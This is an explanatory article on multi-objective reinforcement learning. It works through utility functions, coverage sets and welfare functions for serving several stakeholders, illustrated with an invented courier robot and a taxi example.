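# Aggregating stakeholder utilities over multiple objectives in multi-objective reinforcement learning

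## Vector rewards, utility functions and coverage sets

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from several reward signals at once, such as the power output of a dam and the risk of flooding below it. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises one signal. With several, someone must decide how much of one to give up for more of another, and the people who use the system or live near it may disagree. Researchers have a fairly complete theory of how a program can serve one person's trade-offs, even when those change, but the theory for several people at once is newer and less settled.

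In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. The agent learns by trying actions, observing the rewards that follow, and adjusting its policy to increase the expected return.

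Suppose a courier robot carries parcels along a residential street. The robot and all its numbers are invented for illustration. The robot has two objectives, speed and quiet. Three people have a stake in how it drives: a shop owner who pays for the deliveries, a customer who lives on the street, and a nurse who works nights and sleeps while the robot is out.

With an ordinary learning algorithm, an engineer would have to combine speed and quiet into one reward before training, then adjust the formula until the resulting behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that the engineer has to guess both what the people concerned want and how the formula will change the behaviour. Doubling the weight on a power plant's output, for example, does not double the output. They add that this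 leaves the decision to engineers, who are the wrong people to make it. A single number also makes the behaviour hard to explain afterwards. If a robot breaks a vase, its value estimate may show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. Separate estimates could show the owner a trade-off they can dispute, such as that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%.

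Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a single scalar signal. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) reply in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that converting several objectives into one such signal takes two steps. Somebody must choose a function that combines the objectives into one number, and the result must be a tractable single-objective problem whose rewards still add up over time. The first step fails when nobody knows the preferences yet or can put them into a formula, and the second fails when the preferences are non-linear, because the rewards no longer add up.

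### From reward vectors to utilities

The standard model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a reward function $\mathbf{R}$ whose output is a vector with one component per objective. Only the vector distinguishes it from the ordinary model. The vector return of a run is the discounted sum of its reward vectors:

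$$\mathbf{v}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\mathbf{R}_t$$

In the sum, $T$ is the last time step. If the courier collects (4, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 0) on three successive steps, the vector return without discounting is (10, 1), or ten units of speed and one of quiet. With $\gamma=0.9$ it is (9.22, 0.9). Since chance affects most runs, one usually compares policies by their expected vector return, $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{v}\mid\pi]$.

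Suppose the robot can choose from three policies, and each policy's undiscounted return is the same every day. For speed and quiet respectively, Sprint gives (10, 1), Cruise gives (5, 5) and Creep gives (1, 10). Scalar returns can always be ranked, but Sprint is better than Cruise on speed and worse on quiet, so the vectors alone do not determine which is better. A fourth policy that gave (4, 4) would be worse than Cruise on both objectives, so nobody who likes speed and quiet would want it. A policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and it includes Sprint, Cruise and Creep.

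Completing the order requires a utility function $u$, which turns a vector return into a single number for one person. The simplest kind is linear, $u(\mathbf{v})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, which multiplies each component by a preference weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a car passenger with a tight budget and a bad back, who puts a weight of 0.1 on speed, 0.5 on saving money and 0.4 on comfort. Braking before a speed bump earns (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1), a utility of 1, and accelerating earns (5, −0.2, −1), a utility of 0, so the car should brake.

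The courier's three stakeholders might have these weights on speed and quiet, with these utilities as the result:

| Policy | Vector return (speed, quiet) | Shop owner (0.9, 0.1) | Customer (0.6, 0.4) | Nurse (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | (10, 1) | 9.1 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Cruise | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Creep | (1, 10) | 1.9 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

Linear utility is popular because one can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and then use any single-objective algorithm. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) still focuses mainly on the linear case. But many reasonable preferences are not linear. A stakeholder may need a minimum on one objective before anything else counts, or may care only about whichever objective is doing worst. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery firm that must keep both of its two large clients,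 so its utility is the smaller of the two clients' totals.

Non-linear utility makes learning harder because the best action can depend on the rewards an agent has already collected as well as on its current state. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which assumes that past rewards can be left out of the calculation. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the utility $u$ is the smaller of two reward totals, and the agent's last decision is between a reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). An agent that has already collected (3, 3) should take (4, 4), which brings it to (7, 7) and a utility of 7, because (0, 5) would bring it to (3, 8) and a utility of only 3. An agent that has collected (5, 0) should take (0, 5), which brings it to (5, 5) and a utility of 5, because (4, 4) would bring it to (9, 4) and a utility of only 4.

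### One policy or a stored set

If the designer knows the utility function before training and expects it to stay the same, the agent needs to learn only one policy, which is called single-policy learning. Often the designer does not know the function in advance. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that trades travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily and a new plan takes too long to compute each morning. It is better to compute a set of policies once, with a right one for any price, and select from it each day when the price is known. Their other example is a committee whose members have different agendas and could never agree on weights in advance. People find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to assign values to hypothetical ones, so the algorithm should return a set of policies for them to choose from.

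Multi-policy learning produces such a set. It also helps when people's preferences change. If the courier's customer has a baby and her weight on speed drops from 0.6 to 0.3, Sprint's utility for her falls to 3.7 and Creep's rises to 7.3. An agent that serves only her and has stored both policies can switch to Creep without retraining. Changing behaviour at run time like this is called steering.

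What the set must contain depends on which utility functions might turn up. A coverage set for a class $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions is a set of policies $\mathcal{C}$ that includes a best policy for every member of the class:

$$\forall u\in\mathcal{U}:\ \max_{\pi\in\mathcal{C}}u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all permitted policies. A coverage set should also be small, with no policy in it that is best for nobody. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this utility-based approach, which it calls the more prevalent one, with an older axiomatic approach that takes the Pareto front as the answer from the outset. If all one knows is that people like more of each objective, the utility-based approach arrives at the Pareto front as well, minus duplicates. If one knows that utilities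 are linear, a smaller set will do, the convex coverage set or CCS.

The courier example shows that the CCS can leave out a policy some people would prefer. Let $w$ be the weight on speed. Sprint is then worth $1+9w$, Creep is worth $10-9w$, and Cruise is worth 5 for every $w$. The better of Sprint and Creep is always worth at least 5.5, its value at $w=0.5$, so Cruise is never the best policy for anyone with linear utility, and the CCS contains only Sprint and Creep. Yet no policy dominates Cruise, and a person who judges a policy by its worse objective would value Cruise at 5 and the other two at 1 each. The Roijers survey gives a similar example from mining, where the owner likes a site that yields some of both minerals because it keeps two kinds of client happy, although no pair of prices would make it the most profitable.

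The robot can get around this by tossing a coin each morning to choose between Sprint and Creep. Its average return is then (5.5, 5.5), which dominates Cruise, although nobody on the street gets (5.5, 5.5) on any single day. Roijers and colleagues show that if random mixing is acceptable and only the average return matters, mixing policies from the CCS is sufficient even for non-linear utilities. The full Pareto front is necessary only when utility may be non-linear, the system needs a set of policies, and those policies must be deterministic. They call this surprising, given how routinely the literature aims for the Pareto front.

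### Utility of the average, or average of the utility

Whether that matters depends on when the utility function applies. Under scalarised expected return (SER) one averages the vector returns and then takes the utility. Under expected scalarised return (ESR) one takes the utility of each run and then averages:

$$\text{SER: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{v}\mid\pi]\big)\qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{v})\mid\pi\big]$$

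SER and ESR are equal when utility is linear, but they differ for the person who cares about the worse objective. The coin toss scores 5.5 under SER and only 1 under ESR, because every day is either noisy or slow. Cruise scores 5 under both, so it ranks below the coin toss under SER and above it under ESR.

SER suits a policy that runs many times for someone who cares about the long-run average. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter with a relaxed employer, for whom early days make up for late ones. A commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival needs ESR, as does a patient who will go through a treatment once. The definition of a coverage set carries over to ESR if the expected utility of the return replaces the utility of the expected return, as in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019). Such a set is harder to find because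 a policy's utility depends on the whole distribution of its returns, not just their average.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares ESR and SER in a simulated workplace. Three workers of unequal skill share three tasks of unequal toxicity over a 30-day month, and each worker's dose depends on the task, the worker's skill and some noise. An S-shaped utility function penalises monthly doses above roughly 400 units. Training under ESR produced a rota that kept all three workers near the threshold. Training under SER produced one that rotated the two skilled workers, kept them below the threshold on average, and left the third unprotected. The choice of criterion therefore seems to have determined whether the third worker was protected. However, the experiment used only three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so part of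 the gap may come from the algorithms. The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept.

### Objectives are not stakeholders

Each component of the reward vector represents a person in that workplace and a quality of the deliveries in the courier example. The literature uses "objective" for both. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes both uses. An objective can represent a value, such as safety or economic benefit, or a stakeholder, whose overall satisfaction is expressed as a single number.

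With one objective per stakeholder, Sprint's return would be (9.1, 6.4, 1.9), and the reward function would include the customer's weights, so it would be out of date once her baby arrived and those weights changed. With one objective per value, only her utility function would change. Defining objectives by value can also keep their number small. Vamplew and colleagues note that most existing algorithms are efficient for only a few objectives, and that most work considers two to four. Two hundred households on a street can share the objectives of speed and quiet, but one objective per household would probably be too many for most of those algorithms.

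Hayes and colleagues warn against the opposite confusion, in which a designer treats speed and quiet as rival agents and lets them vote or bargain. Voting rules are meant to settle differences between people, so using them to weigh the several things one person cares about does not guarantee that the person will like the result. Hayes and colleagues do accept another person's utility as an objective for an agent that is meant to be altruistic, so one objective per stakeholder is a legitimate model. Rădulescu and colleagues treat this model as a special case.

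The survey illustrates its general case with a group of friends choosing a holiday. They will all get the same hotel, price, distance from the beach, hours of sun and nearby museums, so they share one vector return. The decision is hard because they value that return differently. A coverage set can be used to identify the holidays worth discussing. The friends may then negotiate, or an outside party may choose for them with some notion of fairness in mind. Most single-agent theory does not address this final choice. It assumes one user with one utility function or, as a footnote in the survey allows, several users whose utility functions can somehow be combined into one.

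When stakeholders hold different trade-offs, it remains an open question who chooses the one the agent acts on, and by what rule. The shop owner and the customer rank Sprint first, so it would win a vote, but it gives the nurse a utility of 1.9. The nurse ranks Creep first. Nobody ranks Cruise first, and a CCS would exclude it, but it is the only one of the three policies that gives everyone a utility of at least 5. A welfare function, which is a rule for combining utilities across people, would select one of the three, but which one depends on the function.

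## The two-level proposal: individual utilities inside a system utility

Vamplew and colleagues proposed a two-level design in 2024. Each stakeholder $i$ has an individual utility function $u_i$ over the objectives, and a system utility, which acts as a welfare function, combines the values of all the $u_i$ into the one number that the agent maximises. The agent also stores a coverage set, which makes steering possible. The paper is a short overview with no algorithm or experiment of its own, but it appears to be the first to describe a single agent with all of these parts.

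Some parts of the 2024 proposal are older. In 2019, Rădulescu and colleagues applied a welfare function to individual utilities, in cases like the friends choosing a holiday. Their welfare function can also depend directly on the vector return. In traffic, for instance, it could count pollution directly, as well as how evenly waiting time is spread across vehicles. Under the 2024 proposal, pollution would matter only if some stakeholder's utility function included it.

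### Three kinds of pluralism

The requirements for the agent come from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), who argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that AI systems should be able to serve people with diverse values. Their main examples are language models, which developers commonly train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method learns a reward from people's ratings of a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues object that RLHF fits the model to the average preference and so treats disagreement as noise. They describe three kinds of benchmark that would encourage pluralism.

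A multi-objective benchmark reports a model's score on each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, without combining the scores. Every model that no other model Pareto-dominates ranks at the top of the leaderboard, so several models can share first place. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to state the formula that combines the scores.

A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can adapt to different scoring formulas. The tester chooses a set $\mathcal{F}$ of formulas, steers the model $\mathcal{M}$ towards each formula $f$, and scores the steered model $\mathcal{M}_f$ by that formula. The total score is $\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}} f(\mathcal{M}_f)$. A model that behaves the same way throughout loses points on every formula that its behaviour does not suit.

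A jury-pluralistic benchmark represents a population, called the jury. Each juror has a function that scores each answer, and a welfare function combines the jurors' scores into one. The tester can pick jurors to mirror a country's population or give more seats to people who usually go unheard, such as users who face extra harassment in an online community.

Vamplew and colleagues turn these tests into three properties for an agent. It should have several objectives, let people adjust the trade-off between them at run time, and take account of stakeholders who disagree. (Sorensen's paper also defines three kinds of pluralistic model, for example one that presents every reasonable answer to a disputed question, but the proposal uses only the benchmarks.)

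A reward vector represents the multiple objectives. One earlier system balances wellbeing, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability, and another tunes a language model on 19 objectives. Storing a set of policies makes it possible to adjust the trade-off between objectives. This may be impractical for very large models, so an alternative is to fine-tune one copy of the model per objective and blend the copies' parameters at run time, as Ramé and colleagues do. Handling disagreement between stakeholders requires an additional method.

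### One objective per stakeholder

According to Vamplew and colleagues, the objectives of an agent that serves a jury must include everything that any stakeholder considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect everyone's interests. If a wheelchair user on the courier's street needs a clear pavement but the agent's only objectives are speed and quiet, no welfare function can make up for the missing objective.

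To meet the second condition, a designer could write one utility function for everybody in advance. According to the paper, this would probably be very difficult, and the function may capture only average preferences, a fault Sorensen and colleagues find in RLHF. A designer could also learn a Pareto set and let people choose from it by consultation or vote, but this takes time and has the known problems of voting.

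The simplest formal version follows Sorensen's definition of a jury. Each of the $n$ stakeholders becomes one of the $d$ objectives, so $d = n$. The system utility is then a welfare function applied to the vector return. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the same model, with a separate reward function for each of $N$ stakeholders. If such an agent stores a set of policies, it can change how much it favours one person over another. But its rewards go out of date when a person's own preferences change, as the customer's did.

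### Four welfare functions

Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be the stakeholders' utilities, and let $u_{(1)}$ be the lowest of them, $u_{(2)}$ the next lowest, and so on. The sum, the minimum, the generalised Gini function (GGF) and Nash welfare are then:

$$W_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i \qquad\qquad W_{\min}=\min_i u_i$$

$$W_{\text{GGF}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,u_{(i)} \qquad\qquad W_{\text{Nash}}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}u_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

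The sum is the utilitarian rule, and it ignores how utility is distributed among users. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) points out that, under this rule, a policy that gives one user 10 and another 0 beats a policy that gives both of them 4. The minimum is the egalitarian rule, and it depends only on the utility of the worst-off user. It scores (5, 5, 5) and (5, 9, 9) the same, although the second is better for two users and worse for none.

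The GGF lies between them. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, adopt it because it has three properties they require of a fair rule. Efficiency means that the score rises when somebody gains and nobody loses. Impartiality means that swapping two people's utilities does not change the score. Equity means that the score rises when some utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

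The GGF has all three properties if its weights are positive and get strictly smaller from the lowest utility to the highest. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, moving one unit of utility from the best-off of three people to the worst-off, without changing their order, raises the score by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The sum of utilities doesn't change. Weights near (1, 0, 0) bring the GGF close to the minimum utility, and nearly equal weights bring it close to the average.

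Impartiality is not always desirable. A shop that pays for the deliveries might reasonably expect more say than a passer-by. Vamplew and colleagues mention an extension by Yu and colleagues for such cases, the Generalised Generalised Gini social welfare function (a footnote confirms the repeated word), which gives some stakeholders priority.

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's utilities, so doubling one person's utility exactly offsets halving another's. As Fan and colleagues stress, its ranking of policies also does not depend on the scale of anyone's utilities, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. The utilities must be positive, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. The average, Nash welfare and the minimum belong to the family of p-means, at $p=1$, $p=0$ and $p=-\infty$.

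### Individual utilities first, then the welfare function

Vamplew and colleagues call an agent fully pluralistic if it has all three of the properties they take from Sorensen. Its objectives are values such as speed and quiet, and each stakeholder's utility $u_i(\mathbf{v})$ goes into the system utility. Their example of a system utility is the GGF, which becomes:

$$\text{GGF}_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{v})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,u_{(i)}(\mathbf{v})$$

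For each stored policy, the agent takes the vector return and computes every stakeholder's utility. It sorts these utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies them by the GGF weights, and adds the results. It then runs the policy with the highest total.

The sum in the paper's Equation 4 runs to $d$, the number of objectives, but it should run to $n$, the number of stakeholders. This looks like a slip carried over from the version with one objective per stakeholder, where $d = n$. In the full version, with two objectives and three stakeholders, the printed sum includes only the two lowest utilities and leaves out the best-off person's. If there are more objectives than stakeholders, the sum has more terms than there are utilities.

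The formulas of the full version also imply that a designer can have the agent learn the Pareto front before knowing who the stakeholders will be, provided that no stakeholder's utility ever falls when the return on an objective rises. None of the four welfare functions falls when a stakeholder's utility rises, so a Pareto-dominated policy can never score higher than the policy that dominates it. The Pareto front therefore contains a best policy for any group of such stakeholders under any of the four functions. Stakeholders can join, leave or change their minds without retraining, unless one of them cares about something that is not yet an objective.

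### The courier on a mixed street

Suppose the courier robot moves to a street with a shop, an office and a resident who sleeps during the day. It has three stored policies. A and B have the same returns as Sprint and Cruise had on the first street, and C is a little faster and louder than Creep. The shop's weights on speed and quiet are (0.9, 0.1), the office's are (0.5, 0.5) and the resident's are (0.1, 0.9). The GGF weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

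| Policy | Return (speed, quiet) | Shop | Office | Resident | Sum | Minimum | GGF | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 9.1 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 16.5 | 1.9 | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| B | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| C | (3, 9) | 3.6 | 6 | 8.4 | 18 | 3.6 | 4.80 | 5.66 |

A's sorted utilities are 1.9, 5.5 and 9.1, so its GGF is $0.6\times1.9+0.3\times5.5+0.1\times9.1=3.70$. C has the highest sum and Nash welfare, while B has the highest minimum and GGF.

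Moving from B to C lowers the shop's utility by 1.4 and raises the office's by 1 and the resident's by 3.4. The sum rises by 3, and Nash welfare also rises because gains of 20% and 68% more than offset the shop's 28% loss. The GGF, however, falls by 0.2, because the shop is now the worst-off and its loss, weighted at 0.6, exceeds the weighted gains of the other two.

That margin is narrow enough that with GGF weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C would score 5.28 and come first, and the proposal includes no method for choosing the weights. The scale of the utilities also matters. If the shop's utilities were all ten times larger, A would have the highest sum and the highest GGF, and C would have the highest minimum. Only the Nash ranking would stay the same, which is a reason to worry about whether people's utilities are comparable at all.

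Now suppose the resident takes a day job and starts to weigh speed and quiet equally. His utilities become 5.5 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. With its original weights, the GGF becomes 5.86 for A, 5.00 for B and 4.56 for C, so the robot switches from B to A. It does this without retraining, by recomputing one person's three utilities and repeating the sorting and adding.

The resident might be surprised that A comes first on all four welfare functions. He and the office now both like C best, so C would beat A in a vote by two to one. But C gives them only half a point more than A does, and it gives the shop 5.5 points less.

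Stakeholders can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Under the original preferences, the GGF selects B, which gives the office a utility of 5, but the office would get 6 from C. If the office exaggerates modestly and reports weights of (0.3, 0.7), the GGF of C rises to 5.16 and the robot switches to C. The shop's utility then drops from 5 to 3.6.

Rădulescu and colleagues suggest mechanism design for problems like this, which means setting up payments so that nobody benefits from lying. They add that this typically requires optimal or nearly optimal policies, and people who can state their preferences exactly. The 2024 proposal does not address the problem.

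### When both levels are linear

Linear utilities are the easiest kind to learn and a sum is the easiest welfare function to compute, but using the two together undoes the second level. Write $\mathbf{p}_i$ for stakeholder $i$'s preference weights, so that $u_i(\mathbf{v})=\mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}$. Let the system utility be a weighted average of the individual utilities, where $\alpha_i\ge 0$ is the importance of stakeholder $i$ and the $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Then:

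$$U(\mathbf{v})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,(\mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\mathbf{p}_i\Big)\cdot\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{p}}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The entries of $\bar{\mathbf{p}}$ are nonnegative, and they sum to 1 because the entries of each $\mathbf{p}_i$ do and so do the $\alpha_i$. So $\bar{\mathbf{p}}$ is a valid set of preference weights, and the agent behaves exactly as if it served one person who held the average view. The plain sum is equivalent to setting every $\alpha_i$ to $1/n$, since multiplying the score by $n$ does not change the ranking.

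On the courier's street, the average of the weights (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9) is (0.5, 0.5), which are also the office's weights. A robot that maximises the sum of the utilities therefore ranks the policies as the office does, and it would behave the same way if the shop and the resident both moved away.

Averaging can leave minorities with poor outcomes. Suppose the street has nine shops and one daytime sleeper, with the same weights as before. The average weight on speed is 0.82, so the average utility is 8.38 for A and 4.08 for C. The robot therefore runs A, and the sleeper gets 1.9, the same as if his preferences had been left out of the average.

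C overtakes A only when the average weight on speed falls below 8/15 (about 0.53). On a street with nine shops, this happens once there are eight sleepers. The first seven don't change the robot's behavior. When the eighth moves in, each sleeper's utility rises from 1.9 to 8.4 and each shop's falls from 9.1 to 3.6.

Giving the sleepers more weight does not lead to a compromise, because B is not the best policy under any weighted average. Fan and colleagues make the general point that a linear function may ignore some users whatever its weights.

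The minimum selects B, which raises the lone sleeper's utility by 3.1 but lowers that of each of the nine shops by 4.1. Some people would find this too great a loss for the sake of protecting him.

Siddique and colleagues show that the GGF equals the smallest weighted sum obtainable by assigning its weights to the people in any order. It can therefore use different averages for different policies, even when every individual utility is linear. On the original street, A gets its lowest score, 3.70, when the resident has weight 0.6 and the shop 0.1, which makes the average weight on speed 0.3. C gets its lowest score, 4.80, when the shop has weight 0.6 and the resident 0.1, which makes the average weight on speed 0.7. No single vector $\bar{\mathbf{p}}$ could replace both averages, so the designer cannot fix one before training.

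In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the individual utilities and the system utility are both linear. Several teachers compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the system estimates each teacher's utility from these comparisons. It then trains a set of policies, each with its own weights over the teachers, and each stakeholder picks the policy that suits them best.

By the argument above, every policy in the set serves some average of the teachers' views if the estimates are accurate. One of their illustrations has two teachers and three rewards, for forward velocity, jump height and energy use. With only two teachers, the averages all lie on the line between their views, so a stakeholder whose view lies off that line may find that no policy in the set fits.

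### Fair every day, or fair on average

B leads under the GGF only if the robot must keep to one policy. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that random choice can produce fairer results than any deterministic policy, and the courier is an example. If the robot picks A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6 each morning, its average return is (5.8, 5.8), so every stakeholder's average utility is 5.8. The GGF of those averages is 5.80, compared with 5.00 for B.

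Siddique and colleagues also state that a convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest possible GGF. In the courier's case, this is true only if the set includes random mixtures. The deterministic policies in the set are A and C, and the better of them scores 4.80, less than B's score. An agent that stores only A and C and is not allowed to mix them will therefore miss the policy with the highest GGF.

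Even when mixing is possible, people may not accept it. The GGF is 3.70 on an A day and 4.80 on a C day, so the robot that mixes them averages 4.36 per day, while B gives 5.00 every day. This is the difference between SER and ESR again, but now the welfare function causes it. Every individual utility in the example is linear, so each stakeholder's average is the same under both criteria.

Researchers disagree about which criterion a fair system should use. Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare, the average of each run's welfare score, because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run and balanced only when averaged over many runs. In their example, a coin toss gives one of two users a return of 1 and the other a return of 0. The Nash welfare of the average returns is 0.5, but the Nash welfare of every run is 0.

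*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead applies the GGF to expected returns, arguing that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is not linear. The mathematics establishes only that, for a concave function such as the GGF or Nash welfare, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of the expected return.

The right criterion seems to depend on the people concerned, as with the two commuters, one relaxed about late days and the other fined for them. The 2024 proposal leaves the choice open.

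### Too little data and too many objectives

Vamplew and colleagues see a shortage of data as a significant obstacle. To build reward models for several values, developers need feedback from many kinds of people on many attributes. The most suitable dataset Vamplew and colleagues know of, PRISM, also records how much each person cares about each attribute, but it is entirely in English and its feedback comes from online workers. Merging datasets is difficult because their ratings cover different attributes.

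Sorensen and colleagues think that estimating each juror's utility function precisely may take a lot of data, and suggest grouping jurors by a characteristic such as nationality. That would save effort, but averaging within a group would hide its members' unusual views before the welfare function was applied.

The other obstacle is that most existing methods can handle only a small number of objectives. A designer might want to use the ten values in Schwartz's theory of basic human values as objectives, for example. Vamplew and colleagues suspect that large numbers of objectives may need fundamentally different methods, as in optimisation, where researchers often use separate algorithms for such problems.

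In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no fully pluralistic agent, though researchers have since built parts of one. Siddique and colleagues (2026) combine the GGF with a stored set of policies, but they apply the GGF directly to the objectives. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues learn a linear utility function and a policy for each group in a society, without a system utility over the groups. *Projection Optimization* (2025) addresses language models that serve several groups at once.

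## A taxi serving four routes: learning a policy for a non-linear system utility

Learning a policy that maximises a welfare function is harder than choosing among the courier's three stored policies, because the agent has to act at every step while the function applies only to the totals at the end. Fan and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022, two years before the two-level proposal. Their agent has one objective per user and applies Nash welfare directly to the vector return, so it has a system utility but no individual utility functions.

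The main test is a simulated taxi on a small grid. Each route has its own origin, destination and endless supply of passengers, and the taxi can carry only one passenger at a time. Delivering a passenger gives a reward of 30 on that route's objective and 0 on the others. Driving gives no reward, and trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place gives −10 on every objective. The number of routes, $n$, is adjustable. With four routes, the taxi receives four rewards at each step, and it must not neglect the route that is hardest to serve.

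A taxi that maximises total deliveries will favour the short routes. Raising the reward for a neglected route may only make the taxi neglect another one. The paper opens with engineers at an imaginary delivery company who run into this problem.

### Why the Bellman update fails

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates the return from that point on if the agent takes action $a$ and acts well afterwards. When the agent takes the action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm moves the entry towards

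$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman update. Nothing in it depends on the rewards the agent collected before it reached $s$, which is harmless if welfare is linear. Let $\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}}$ be the accrued reward, meaning the total so far on each objective, and let $\mathbf{G}$ be the return still to come. Then

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}}+\mathbf{G})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}}+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{G}$$

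The first term on the right is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot affect which action is best.

Nash welfare does not split up this way. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), from the same group, give an example that uses the product of two totals. An agent that has already collected (0, 10) should take a further (10, 0) rather than (1, 1), although (1, 1) has the higher product on its own.

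The courier has the same problem if a run lasts a five-day week instead of a day. The GGF, with its weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then applies to each stakeholder's total for the week. On Friday morning, the best choice depends on what the robot did from Monday to Thursday:

| Monday to Thursday | GGF with A on Friday | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days of A, two of C | 25.5 | 26.8 | 29.0 |
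| One day of A, three of C | 29.0 | 26.7 | 26.5 |
| Ignored (Friday alone) | 3.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

After two days of each policy, the resident is worst off, so the robot should run C. After one day of A and three of C, the shop is worst off, so the robot should run A. A robot that considers only Friday runs B in both cases and loses more than two points.

### Adding accrued rewards to the state

The usual remedy is to make the accrued reward part of the state. "Friday, with (26, 20) collected" and "Friday, with (19, 28) collected" are then different states, and each can have its own best action. Peng and colleagues prove that a form of the Bellman equation holds again if the state also includes the number of steps left, $t$, out of a total of $T$:

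$$V^*(s,\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}},t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\;V^*\big(s',\ \mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}}+\gamma^{T-t}\mathbf{R}(s,a),\ t-1\big)$$

When no steps are left, $V^*$ is the welfare of the accrued reward, $W(\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}})$. The welfare function is therefore applied once, to the final totals, and the calculation works backwards from there. For the courier's week, the calculation gives two days of A and three of C, in any order. Every stakeholder ends the week with 29, compared with 25 if B ran every day.

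In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) reach the same result by changing the reward. At each step, the agent earns the increase in the welfare of its running total, $W(\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}}+\mathbf{r})-W(\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}})$. These rewards sum to the welfare of the whole run because the intermediate terms cancel. An ordinary single-objective algorithm can then learn the policy, provided that its input includes the running total.

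Adding accrued rewards to the state makes the state space larger. The courier's week has five states without accrued rewards and 35 with them, because the robot can reach Friday with any of 15 different totals. With fractional or discounted rewards, totals rarely repeat, and Kim and colleagues note that the enlarged state space is generally continuous even if the original one is finite. Peng and colleagues therefore round the totals down to a grid. If each objective gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step for 100 steps, and the grid spacing is 0.5, there are about 200 possible totals for one objective, 40,000 for two and 1.6 billion for four.

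This favours the two-level design. A courier whose objectives are speed and quiet has to remember only two totals, however many people live on the street, because it can compute everyone's utility from them. With one objective per stakeholder, as in the taxi example, the agent has to remember a total for each person.

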